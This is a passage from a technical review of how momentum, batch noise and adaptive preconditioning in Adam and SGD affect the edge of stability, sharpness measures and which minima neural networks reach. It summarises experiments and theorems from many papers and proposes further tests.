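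| Network | β1 | η | Preconditioned sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0.001 | 3.35 | 2.02 |
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.001 | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected | 0.9 | 0.01 | 5.07 | 1.97 |
| ResNet | 0 | 0.0003 | 2.89 | 2.02 |
| ResNet | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | 0.0003 | 2.76 | 2.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

With β1 = 0.9 and moderate learning rates, the two measures nearly agree, so the earlier experiments measured close to the right quantity. The difference matters at β1 = 0 or at a high learning rate. This difference weakens any claim that Adam ends at minima that are flat in its own coordinates, since the curvature can be well above the limit in directions that Adam is not using. Not every run reaches the edge. An LSTM with β1 = 0.9 had an active curvature of only 1.47 in the second half of its 4,000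 steps.

Fong and Yang prove that the feedback works in some simple cases. On a quadratic with a single curved direction and β2 above β1², Adam with the default memories cannot stay below 1.99 on this scale forever. Above 2, the growing gradients usually raise v and bring the curvature back down. But from some starting states in which momentum opposes the position, the oscillation can shrink even though the curvature is too high. The condition on β2 is essentially the boundary at which Gould and Tanaka saw updates begin to grow exponentially. For general loss functions, the proof covers only β1 = 0, so no theorem yet covers Adam with momentum on a neural network.

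Near the limit, successive gradients should point in almost opposite directions. Fong and Yang measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for exact reversal. It was strongly negative in all sixteen variants of a small network. In GPT-2 medium with the default β1 and β2, it was below −0.5 on 65 per cent of steps between 4,000 and 8,000. With β2 = 0.95, a common choice for language models, it was that low on only 2 per cent of steps late in training, even without batch noise, so full-batch Adam does not always show clear reversal.

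Where reversal does occur, much of the motion is wasted going back and forth, but the loss still falls. Late in training a fully connected network with β1 = 0.9, the loss halfway between successive positions was about two thirds of the loss at those positions. Averaging the parameters thus removes some of the extra loss caused by oscillation while staying in the same valley.

### How batch noise changes the cap

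With random batches, the curvature varies from step to step, and this lowers the limit. Suppose that SGD minimises a one-dimensional quadratic whose curvature is s on the current batch and S on average, and that every example has its minimum at x = 0. A step multiplies x by 1 − ηs, so the mean of x² changes by the factor

(1 − ηS)² + η² Var(s)

The mean squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if the average curvature S is below 2/(η(1 + Var(s)/S²)), where η is the step size and s is the curvature of a sampled batch. If one example in ten has curvature 10S and the rest have none, the limit on S falls from 2/η to 0.2/η for single-example batches and to 1.05/η for batches of ten.

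Adam's preconditioned sharpness also falls as batches get smaller. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at three batch sizes. The preconditioned sharpness almost reached the limit of 38/η with the largest batches and stayed lower with the smaller ones. They also trained translation models while raising the learning rate over 40,000 steps, which steadily lowers the limit. With batches of 10,240, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the limit and then followed it down. With batches of 1,024, it followed the same pattern slightly below the limit. This is good evidence that the learning rate controls the curvature, because the curvature fell as the learning rate rose within a single run.

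With more noise, the level is much lower. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that for a ResNet-32 with batches of 1,000, the preconditioned sharpness ended at 16 to 27 per cent of 38/η. It was still inversely proportional to η, as we would expect at an edge. Fong and Yang saw a similar decline in GPT-2 medium when they gave Adam only some of the 64 sequences at each step. On the scale where the limit is 2, these are their values for the full set of sequences with β1 = 0.9:

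| Sequences per step | Preconditioned sharpness | Active curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| 32 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Without momentum, the active curvature did not fall below the limit at any of these batch sizes, and with the smallest batches it was about twice the limit. Noise and momentum together seem to lower the curvature, at least in this model.

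Work on SGD suggests a reason. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) studies batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. With momentum written in Adam's form, batch sharpness settles at 2(1 + β1)/(η(1 − β1)) for large batches but only at 2/η for small ones. Small batches therefore lose the increase in the limit that momentum gives in full-batch training, a factor of 19 at β1 = 0.9. Measurements for Adam are not far from the small-batch value. In the ResNet-32, the preconditioned batch sharpness levelled off at 3/η to 4/η, and converting Fong and Yang's measurements for a fully connected network with batches of 50 gives about 4/η. Nobody has yet derived the corresponding limit for Adam, so the agreement is only suggestive.

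Language models probably train near this noisier kind of edge. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model with Adam on 3 billion tokens. From saved checkpoints, they ran preconditioned SGD on a simplified version of the loss to find which combinations of learning rate and batch size diverged. With large batches, the original run had been close to the ordinary edge of stability. With small and medium batches, it had been close to a stochastic edge, where raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch could make SGD on the simplified loss diverge. Cai and colleagues, who studied models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, had found only large-batch training at the edge. But they varied only the learning rate, and Meterez and colleagues point out that this cannot separate the two kinds of instability.

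Noise also changes what the cap means for raw curvature. In full-batch training, oscillations can raise v as far as stability requires. When noise dominates v, an oscillation must be about as large as the noise before it changes v much. If we again assume Σ ≈ H/B and a Hessian with one curved direction, then Pⱼ = √(Hⱼⱼ/B) and the preconditioned sharpness works out as

√B Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ

A cap on preconditioned sharpness therefore also caps the sum that Adam lowers in its slow drift. With η = 0.001, batches of 1,000 and a preconditioned sharpness cap of 4/η, the sum can be at most 126. This allows a raw sharpness of up to 16,000 if the curved direction lies along a single parameter, but only 0.016 if it is spread evenly over a million parameters. The learning rate thus limits the curvature that Adam can tolerate, but the limit on raw sharpness can vary a millionfold with how the curvature is distributed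 among the parameters.

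## Does momentum itself change which minimum is reached?

In the heavy-ball account, inertia determines which minimum Adam reaches, so removing momentum should change the minimum. The theories of escape and of slow drift predict no such change, because momentum hardly alters the fluctuations around a minimum. Experiments can test this by varying momentum, but the answer depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, because momentum also changes how far each gradient moves the parameters.

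### What to hold fixed

In Polyak's form of momentum, with step size α and momentum β, each gradient moves the parameters by α times its size immediately, βα times its size at the next step, and so on. These factors sum to α/(1 − β), the effective learning rate. With β = 0.9 this is 10α, so adding momentum without changing α raises the effective learning rate tenfold. Adam weights each new gradient by 1 − β1, so its effective learning rate, apart from the preconditioner, is η for every β1 and needs no rescaling when β1 changes.

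Momentum also changes the largest sharpness at which training is stable, which is 2(1 + β)/α. The table compares momentum of 0.9 with plain gradient descent at learning rate η₀.

| Comparison | α | Effective learning rate | Largest stable sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | η₀ | η₀ | 2/η₀ |
| Momentum, same α | η₀ | 10η₀ | 3.8/η₀ |
| Momentum, same effective learning rate | 0.1η₀ | η₀ | 38/η₀ |
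| Momentum, same stability limit | 1.9η₀ | 19η₀ | 2/η₀ |

No choice of α gives gradient descent with momentum both the same effective learning rate and the same stability limit as gradient descent without it. With equal effective learning rates, the momentum version remains stable at up to 19 times the sharpness, and with equal stability limits it moves 19 times as far down a constant slope.

### Small learning rates

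*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) makes the main case against momentum. It begins with the common belief that momentum helps by averaging out gradient noise, and compares SGD with and without momentum at equal effective learning rates.

If the gradient has a constant mean and independent noise of variance σ² at each step, momentum smooths a parameter's path but hardly changes the distribution of its final position. With β = 0.9, averaging makes the variance of a single step 19 times smaller, but successive steps then share much of the same noise, so their errors cancel less. After 1,000 steps, the variance of the parameter's position is 1,000η²σ² without momentum and about 990η²σ² with it.

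Their first theorem extends this to general smooth losses with well-behaved noise. Over T/η steps, for any fixed T, averages over many runs of the two methods differ by at most a constant times

√(η/(1 − β))

The theorem allows β to approach 1 as η shrinks if 1 − β shrinks more slowly than η. If the two shrink in proportion, the methods have different limits. This proportional scaling is the one that preserves the ball's mass in the coupled equations for Adam, so the theorem establishes neutrality only where the inertia vanishes in the limit. The bound is also of little use at large learning rates. For SGD with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, η is 1 and the expression above is 3.2.

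A second theorem covers the drift along a manifold of minimisers over about 1/η² steps. It allows 1 − β to shrink as a power of η, with an exponent between 0 and 1, and shows that both methods follow the same slow equation. In that limit, momentum adds no bias toward flatter parts of the manifold.

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments at ordinary learning rates. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with momentum β = 0.9, tuning the learning rate α at each batch size, and then trained it with plain SGD at α/(1 − β). The two performed about equally well at smaller batch sizes, such as 1,024, but momentum was clearly better at larger ones. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, on five classification tasks with 512 examples per class. Accuracy differed most on one of the inference tasks, where it was 87.7 per cent without momentum and 88.4 with it. That difference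 is about the size of the variation between runs.

One experiment tested why momentum helps with large batches by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512. At the best learning rate for momentum, plain SGD did worse. The learning rate was then divided by a factor ℓ, the number of steps was multiplied by ℓ, and the noise was amplified to keep its total effect the same. This reduces the effect of curvature by a factor of ℓ. As ℓ grew, the gap between the methods closed. Momentum's benefit therefore seems to come from handling curvature when steps are large, rather than from reducing noise.

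### Large catapults

When the sharpness exceeds the stability limit, momentum can strongly affect where training ends. Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied this case with full batches in *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults*. A catapult is a single spike in the loss accompanied by a large drop in sharpness.

Their simplest example is the loss L(u, v) = ½u²v² for u ≥ 0. Every point with v = 0 is a minimum, with sharpness u². They started at u = 10 with a tiny v, and chose the learning rates so that the starting sharpness of 100 was half a per cent above the stability limit for both methods. In each case the oscillation in v pushes u down until training is stable again. Sharpness fell only from 100 to about 99 with gradient descent and to about 96 with momentum, but the drop with momentum was 3.89 times as large.

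The difference comes from how fast the oscillation grows and fades. Plain gradient descent multiplies v by −1.01 at each step near the start and by about −0.99 near the end, so the oscillation fades about as slowly as it grew. With β = 0.9, the oscillation grows by 10 per cent a step at the start but, as in the quadratic bowl, never fades by more than about 5 per cent a step. It therefore continues for some time after the sharpness has fallen below the limit, and keeps pushing u down. The momentum that u has built up also carries it further down.

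Phunyaphibarn and colleagues separated these two effects by switching between plain gradient descent and momentum when the sharpness crossed the limit. Sharpness dropped least with plain gradient descent, more with momentum only before the crossing, more still with momentum only after it, and most with momentum throughout.

They argue that the larger learning rate cannot explain the result, because 3.89 exceeds the factor of 1.9 by which they raised α. However, the effective learning rate rose by a factor of 19, and it changed by the same factor at every switch. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of inertia from that of longer effective steps. Steps that long would have put plain gradient descent far beyond its stability limit, so momentum may matter here mainly because it allows them.

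Similar drops occurred in larger models, including a ResNet-20 and three-layer networks trained on 1,000 or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With momentum, the sharpness fell much further below the limit. It then rose again on the larger set but sometimes stayed low on the smaller one, which Phunyaphibarn and colleagues tentatively attribute to neurons that had stopped responding to any input. With β = 0.99, momentum carried one small model past its flattest minimum to a sharper one. Flatter solutions did not always generalise better.

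In a catapult, as in the heavy-ball picture, momentum carries the parameters towards flatter regions. But a catapult starts only once the sharpness reaches the stability limit and the minimum becomes unstable, and the parameters then move along a connected valley. The heavy ball has to cross a barrier between two stable minima.

### A stronger penalty on steep slopes

At equal effective learning rates, momentum can still favour flatter regions while the loss is falling. Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, derive the same squared-gradient penalty that arises for a ball of small mass. At effective learning rate η, its coefficient is η(1 + β)/(4(1 − β)), which is 0.25η without momentum and 4.75η with β = 0.9. This is compatible with the result of Wang and colleagues, because the penalty is proportional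 to η and disappears in the limit they study.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the formula on a network with two weights, much like the one with loss ½(ab − 1)². They started at (2.8, 3.4) and used an effective learning rate of 0.01 with β = 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. All four runs reached a perfect fit, and those with larger β ended with a smaller a² + b². In this network a² + b² determines the sharpness, so more momentum led to a flatter minimum at the same effective learning rate. The experiment is small, but it compares flatness directly.

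For larger networks, the measure was test accuracy. On 1,000 MNIST images with full batches, a ResNet-18 reached 95.72 per cent at the best learning rate without momentum and 96.22 per cent at the best β. The effective learning rates differed in that comparison, but were all 0.1 in a series of CIFAR-10 runs with batches of 640 and no weight decay or learning-rate schedule. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the last five epochs and three random starts.

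| Network | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 85.1 ± 5.4 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 88.6 ± 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 78.7 ± 9.3 | 81.5 ± 0.9 | 82.4 ± 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.0 ± 1.5 | 80.7 ± 0.7 | 82.4 ± 0.7 |
| WideResNet-16-8 | 72.5 ± 7.4 | 71.8 ± 9.8 | 75.4 ± 2.8 |

Accuracy rose with β in most rows, as the penalty predicts. But a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points suggests that some runs with little momentum were still fluctuating widely at the end. Part of the gain may come from steadier training at a high learning rate rather than from a flatter minimum.

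Ghosh and colleagues suggest that momentum's lower noise per step hurts generalisation and partly offsets the benefit of the penalty. Wang and colleagues' calculation makes this doubtful, because the reduction in noise nearly disappears over many steps.

### Old gradients that keep teaching a feature

Inertia can also change which solution training reaches for reasons unrelated to flatness. Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, study a classification problem in which every example contains the same useful feature. The feature is strong in most examples, but in a small fraction μ it is weak and noise dominates.

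Full-batch gradient descent first learns the feature from the strong examples. Their gradients then become small, and the updates come mainly from the weak examples, whose gradients are mostly noise. The network fits the weak examples by memorising this noise, so it misclassifies new weak examples. With momentum, the running average of gradients still contains the large earlier gradients from the strong examples. These keep increasing the weight on the feature until the network can classify the weak examples too, before it memorises their noise.

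For a convolutional network with one hidden layer, Jelassi and Li prove that the test error is at least about μ without momentum and far smaller with it. The proof requires a large learning rate for momentum and a memory that grows almost in proportion to the dimension of the input patches. Of the momentum results here, this is the closest to a ball that keeps rolling after the slope has levelled off, and the continued motion helps the network because it is in a useful direction.

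They looked for the same effect in a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. They made a random 10 per cent of the images harder to classify by shuffling their colour channels. Full-batch gradient descent classified 34.8 per cent of the altered test images correctly, and adding momentum raised this to 53.3 per cent. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

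The benefit depends heavily on the data and the training method. On purely Gaussian inputs, which share no such feature, momentum brought no general improvement. On CIFAR-10 it did not help at very small batch sizes, and the benefit grew with the batch size, much as Wang and colleagues found on ImageNet. These runs used neither batch normalisation nor data augmentation, two standard techniques that improve generalisation. With both, momentum helped only slightly, and only with large batches.

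### Momentum in GANs

The heavy-ball account of Adam began with GANs, but GAN researchers have tended to reduce momentum. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (DCGAN, 2015) reports that training oscillated and was unstable with β1 = 0.9, and that lowering it to 0.5 helped to stabilise training. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAN papers had used less momentum over time, and that some of the most successful, including the one that introduced WGAN-GP, used none. Heusel and colleagues later tested their two learning rates on WGAN-GP.

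Gidel and colleagues explain the trend with a simple game in which one player chooses θ to lower the product θφ and the other chooses φ to raise it. In continuous time, the players circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) forever. When they take simultaneous discrete steps with step size η, their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, so they spiral outwards.

Momentum makes this worse because the players' direction keeps turning. A direction that was tangent to the circle a few steps ago now points slightly outwards, and so does an average of past directions. Negative momentum (β < 0) subtracts some of that outward motion. Gidel and colleagues prove that if the players take turns, the game converges with β = −½ for one player and no momentum for the other. In a numerical test of the same game, β = −0.1 converged and β = +0.1 diverged.

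They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They kept the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied the discriminator's, and negative values generally gave better samples. They used the original "saturating" GAN loss, which is known to be hard to train, so the result may not carry over to other GANs.

This evidence concerns convergence and doesn't show whether momentum favors flat minima. In the simple game, each player's loss is linear in its own parameter, so its curvature is zero everywhere and no point is flatter than another. A GAN that trains well without momentum could have ended at a sharp or a flat point. The success of such GANs does count against Heusel and colleagues' practical argument, since inertia is evidently not necessary to avoid mode collapse. Inertia may still help in some designs, but in a game it can also keep the networks from converging.

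### How far the learning rate explains the disagreement

Differences in learning rate explain much of the disagreement about whether momentum changes which minimum SGD reaches. With small learning rates or small batches, momentum makes little difference when the effective learning rates are equal. Kovachki and Stuart's autoencoder runs fit this pattern. With larger learning rates and batches, curvature limits the step size, and momentum changes that limit.

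Whether momentum leads to flatter or sharper minima depends on which quantity the experimenter matches between runs with and without momentum. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues match the stability limit and find flatter minima with momentum. At equal effective learning rates, momentum has a higher stability limit, which lets training continue into much sharper regions. Regis and Chewi illustrate this with a three-layer network trained on CIFAR, where the sharpness threshold is higher with momentum.

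Full-batch Adam behaves similarly. At equal η, Fong and Yang measured preconditioned sharpness 11 to 13 times higher with β1 = 0.9 than with β1 = 0 in a fully connected network, a ResNet and GPT-2 medium. This is the opposite of what the heavy-ball account predicts. Ghosh and colleagues' two-weight example shows that the gradient penalty can have the larger effect when training stays well below the stability limit. Near the limit, the fact that momentum raises it seems to matter more. The comparison is inconclusive for Adam, however, because runs with different β1 also develop different preconditioners, and a higher preconditioned sharpness need not mean a higher raw sharpness.

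Jelassi and Li's theorem holds for plain gradient descent at any reasonable learning rate, so the learning rate does not fully explain why momentum reaches a different solution in their problem. This is good evidence that inertia can affect which minimum is reached, but it is not evidence that inertia leads to a flat one.

### An experiment that could settle it for Adam

A direct test would train the same network from the same starting points, with the same batch order, at β1 = 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Keeping η and β2 fixed would match the nominal effective step size. A second set of runs could replay v from a single reference run, so that all runs have the same preconditioner P at each step and their actual effective learning rates match too.

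At several fixed values of the training loss, the experimenter would average the parameters over a few steps to remove most of the oscillation, then measure the raw and the preconditioned sharpness. For the preconditioned sharpness, they would use both each run's own P and a common one. The sweep should cover small and large learning rates, and both full and small batches, because the accounts differ most clearly across these conditions.

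| Account | Effect of raising β1, full batch | Effect of raising β1, small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball | flatter | flatter, though noise shortens the coasting |
| Memory, with β2 = 0.999 | flatter | sharper |
| Escape and slow drift | no prediction without noise | almost none |
| Stability | higher cap on preconditioned sharpness | probably little, judging by SGD |

Cattaneo and Shigida's prediction in the second row concerns the 1-norm of the gradient, so the experiment should record that norm as well. For full batches, the stability account implies that the preconditioned sharpness should level off near 2/η, 6/η, 38/η and 398/η at the four values of β1.

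One more sweep would separate the effect of inertia from that of step size by raising η in proportion to (1 + β1)/(1 − β1), which keeps the stability limit constant. If more momentum gives flatter minima only in this sweep, the likely cause is the longer effective steps that momentum allows. For the heavy-ball account to hold, minima must also become flatter with more momentum at fixed η, including at learning rates where training stays below the stability limit.

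## Are Adam's solutions flatter or sharper than those of SGD?

If Adam prefers flat minima, a network trained with Adam should end in a region of lower curvature than the same network trained with SGD. The best-known early comparisons of the two optimizers measured test error instead of curvature, and later papers often attributed Adam's higher test error to sharper minima. However, the flatter solution often isn't the one with lower test error.

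### Test error and tuning

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) compared SGD with Adam and other adaptive methods for training networks on image classification, character-level language modelling and parsing. The adaptive methods did worse on test data, often even when they fitted the training data as well or better.

They also constructed a problem that SGD solves and Adam does not. Labels are +1 or −1, with +1 more common. The first input equals the label, the next two are always 1, and each remaining input is non-zero for only one example. Because adaptive methods move every coordinate at about the same speed, they give the first three inputs the same positive weight τ. A new example with label y then gets the score τ(y + 2), which is 3τ or τ, so the classifier always predicts +1. SGD gives the first input more weight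 than the two constant inputs combined.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, attributed much of the practical gap to tuning. Adam becomes SGD with momentum when ε is very large and η is raised in proportion, so a wide enough search over Adam's settings should find one that does at least as well. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with wider tuning, the difference in test error disappeared. This result is less relevant to flatness, because an Adam run with a huge ε shows little about the minima that adaptive step sizes reach.

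With narrower tuning, image classifiers still show a gap. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* gives these test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset and network | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 63.5 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
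| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 76.9 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 78.8 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The search covered learning rates from 0.001 to 10 and chose 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam and AdamW. Since 0.001 was the lowest value tested, a smaller one might have helped the adaptive methods. The gap is already small on CIFAR-10, except for VGG11, but it is between 4 and 7 points on CIFAR-100. Adam had a similar deficit in Xie and colleagues' tests of Adai, though AdamW closed most of it.

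Adam usually works better than SGD for Transformers. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kunstner and colleagues that attributes this to SGD doing badly when many examples belong to rare classes, such as uncommon words in text, while Adam is less sensitive to them. Fine-tuning can be an exception, since SGD with momentum is the established choice for adapting pretrained vision Transformers to new image datasets.

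### Sharpness after careful tuning

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) tuned the optimisers more thoroughly than in any other direct comparison of sharpness. They trained a convolutional network similar to VGG on CIFAR-10 for 16 epochs. For each optimiser they ran 128 to 512 trials to find the settings with the best validation accuracy, then trained 64 networks with those settings. They did this once with a fixed learning rate and once with a rate that fell linearly.

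They measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue and adaptive sharpness, which is the largest rise in loss when each weight may move only in proportion to its own size. Unlike the raw Hessian, adaptive sharpness does not depend on units. In the network with two weights, changing a and b by small fractions p and q changes the product ab by about p + q at every point on the curve ab = 1. If p² + q² may be at most ρ², the largest rise in loss is about ρ² everywhere on the curve, so (1, 1) and (2, ½) are equally flat by this measure.

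| Learning rate | Optimiser | Raw sharpness | Adaptive sharpness (× 100) | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | SGD | 62 | 2.06 | 87% | 80% |
| Fixed | Adam | 134 | 1.93 | 91% | 87% |
| Falling | SGD | 3 | 0.32 | 98% | 92% |
| Falling | Adam | 105 | 0.56 | 99% | 92% |

With a falling learning rate, which is closer to normal practice, Adam's solutions were sharper on both measures, by a factor of about 35 on the raw measure but less than 2 on the adaptive one. Most of the raw difference therefore probably came from the scale of the weights. With a fixed rate, the adaptive values differed by only about one standard error, and neither optimiser had fitted the training data well enough for us to be confident that it had reached a minimum.

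The flatter solutions were not always more accurate. With a falling learning rate, SGD and Adam were equally accurate, although SGD's solution was flatter. With a fixed rate, Adam was more accurate despite its higher raw sharpness. Čović and colleagues also tested Muon, an optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix roughly equally strong in all directions. With a falling rate, the two versions of Muon had the highest adaptive sharpness, about 0.7 in the table's units, and the best validation accuracy, 93 and 94 per cent.

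Their version of Adam adds weight decay to the gradient, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights separately. This difference may matter a great deal. In *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning*, plots of the loss around a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 show Adam in a sharper minimum than SGD. But AdamW had the very low Hessian eigenvalues mentioned earlier, a low trace and lower accuracy. So a result for Adam doesn't necessarily hold for AdamW.

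### When the measure decides the answer

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) proposes another measure that does not depend on units, tr(G⁻¹H). Here G is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the gradients of the log-probability when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. Changing a parameter's units scales H and G by the same factors, which cancel in the trace.

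They trained a three-layer network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table compares runs with a batch size of 128, averaged over three random seeds. SGD's learning rate was 0.01.

| Dataset | Optimiser | Trace of H | Fisher sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 24.6 | 12,285 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | Adam | 7.8 | 3,895 | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 826 | 386,247 | 80.3% |
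| CIFAR-10 | Adam | 1,158 | 226,738 | 79.4% |

On MNIST, Adam's solution is flatter by both measures. On CIFAR-10, it is sharper by the trace and flatter by the Fisher measure, while SGD is slightly more accurate.

The estimate of G probably accounts for this reversal. To make the calculation feasible, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal entries and add a damping constant λ:

Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ/(Gⱼⱼ + λ)

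On MNIST, the Fisher measure is close to 500 times the trace for both optimisers. The paper attributes this constant ratio to Fisher entries of nearly equal size. But Fisher entries should grow with the curvature, and the trace varied more than a hundredfold between the paper's MNIST runs. The ratio seems more likely to come from a damping constant of about 0.002 that outweighs nearly all the entries, although the paper gives a much smaller value, 10⁻⁶, for a related calculation. If damping does dominate, the Fisher measure on MNIST is the trace multiplied by a constant.

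On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 468 for SGD and 196 for Adam. If each Fisher entry is about equal to the corresponding curvature h, as it should be near a good fit, then a parameter contributes h/(h + 0.002). This is about 500h for small h but never exceeds 1, so curvature concentrated in a few parameters counts for less than the same amount spread over many. That would explain how Adam can have the larger trace but the smaller Fisher sharpness. The sum of square roots that Adam lowers under label noise also discounts concentrated curvature.

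Without damping, the measure tr(G⁻¹H) equals the number of parameters at every minimum where G equals H, so it can't be used to compare those minima. In the theory, the printed bound on test loss gets smaller as Fisher sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what Ahmed and colleagues conclude from it.

The ranking also depends on SGD's learning rate. In a single MNIST run at 0.05 instead of 0.01, SGD's Fisher sharpness was 168, far below Adam's, and its accuracy rose to 98.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the same change lowered SGD's Fisher sharpness to 148,639, also below Adam's, but accuracy fell to 74.8 per cent. The networks are small, there are only three seeds, and Ahmed and colleagues describe no tuning of Adam. Their results are stronger evidence that the ranking can change with the measure and the settings than that either optimiser generally finds flatter solutions.

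### How many parameters carry the curvature

There is more direct evidence that Adam concentrates curvature. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST. They followed the direction e of highest curvature and computed

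Σⱼ eⱼ⁴, with e of length 1

If the direction involves k parameters equally, this sum is 1/k. Under Adam it rose to about 0.1, so roughly ten of the network's 90,000 parameters dominated the sharpest direction. Under SGD it fell towards 0.00001, the value for a direction that involves all the parameters equally.

This matches the theory of Li and colleagues, although that theory concerns the slow drift after the network has fitted its data. The pattern was strongest with large learning rates and small to moderate batches and did not hold with full batches, which suggests that gradient noise contributes to it. In the matrix-factorisation experiments of Li and colleagues, Adam likewise had a lower sum of square roots but a higher trace than SGD.

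Marjankowska and colleagues used five random starts and fixed learning rates of 0.01 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam. SGD had the lowest test accuracy on both datasets, but this ranking means little because the learning rates were not tuned for accuracy. The contrast in concentration, however, held across most of the learning rates and batch sizes they tried.

### Curvature in language models

Hessian eigenvalues take a lot of compute to calculate for large models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead measure critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the optimiser's current update direction would raise the loss. Finding η_c usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For RMSProp on a quadratic, critical sharpness equals Fong and Yang's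 active curvature.

In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, the preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same course but oscillated somewhat below the limit. Kalra and colleagues also found that curvature rose during training of OLMo-2, an openly published language model with 7 billion parameters. For β1 = 0.9, weight decay of strength γ changes the limit from 38/η to 19(2/η − γ), a negligible difference at η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1.

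These results show that large language models can train near the edge of stability, but they do not show whether AdamW or SGD reaches flatter solutions. AdamW's limit applies to preconditioned sharpness and SGD's to raw sharpness, so comparing the two limits would not answer this.

Work on Muon uses still other measures. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes the highest curvature along any update of the size Muon allows and divides it by a matching measure of the gradient. *MONA* (2026) records how much the loss rises after a move of 0.001 along the gradient. After 500 steps of training a 6-billion-parameter model, this increase was 0.00063 for the paper's proposed optimiser and 0.00072 for Muon. A slope of about 0.7 would produce such an increase without any curvature, so this number may mainly measure the size of the gradient.

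A fair comparison would apply the same sharpness measure to models that SGD and AdamW had trained to the same loss. This is harder for language models than for image classifiers because SGD often trains language models poorly.

### Different features, whatever the sharpness

Two networks can differ in ways that no measure of sharpness captures. Vasudeva and colleagues study which features a network learns to use under different optimisers. In their main example, negative points form one cluster on the left of a plane, and positive points form two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The horizontal coordinate alone separates most points. A vertical coordinate far from zero also suggests that a point is positive.

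With gradient descent, every neuron in a two-layer network turns towards the horizontal axis, and the network learns a straight boundary. Adam with β1 = β2 = 0 moves both coordinates of a weight by the same amount at each step, so the network also learns the weaker vertical feature. Some neurons settle on the diagonals and the boundary bends, which brings it closer to the best possible classifier. Vasudeva and colleagues prove both results for idealised training with unlimited data. Neither method uses momentum here, so inertia cannot explain the difference. We also cannot compare the sharpness of the solutions, because the weights grow without limit and only their directions converge, so there is no minimum at which to measure it.

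Equal step sizes help here because the neglected input is useful. The same property made Adam fail in Wilson and colleagues' example, where it gave useless inputs too much weight.

In one test on real images, Vasudeva and colleagues added a coloured patch to MNIST digits so that its colour predicted the class, then swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6 per cent correctly and the one trained with Adam 86 per cent. In another dataset, each image combined a digit, which agreed with the label 95 per cent of the time, with a picture of a car or truck, which always did. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 0.8 per cent for SGD and 14.2 per cent for Adam. After the last layer alone was retrained on balanced data, accuracy rose to 71.0 per cent for SGD and 84.7 per cent for Adam. Adam's network had therefore learned more about the vehicles than SGD's,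 even though its original last layer made little use of that information.

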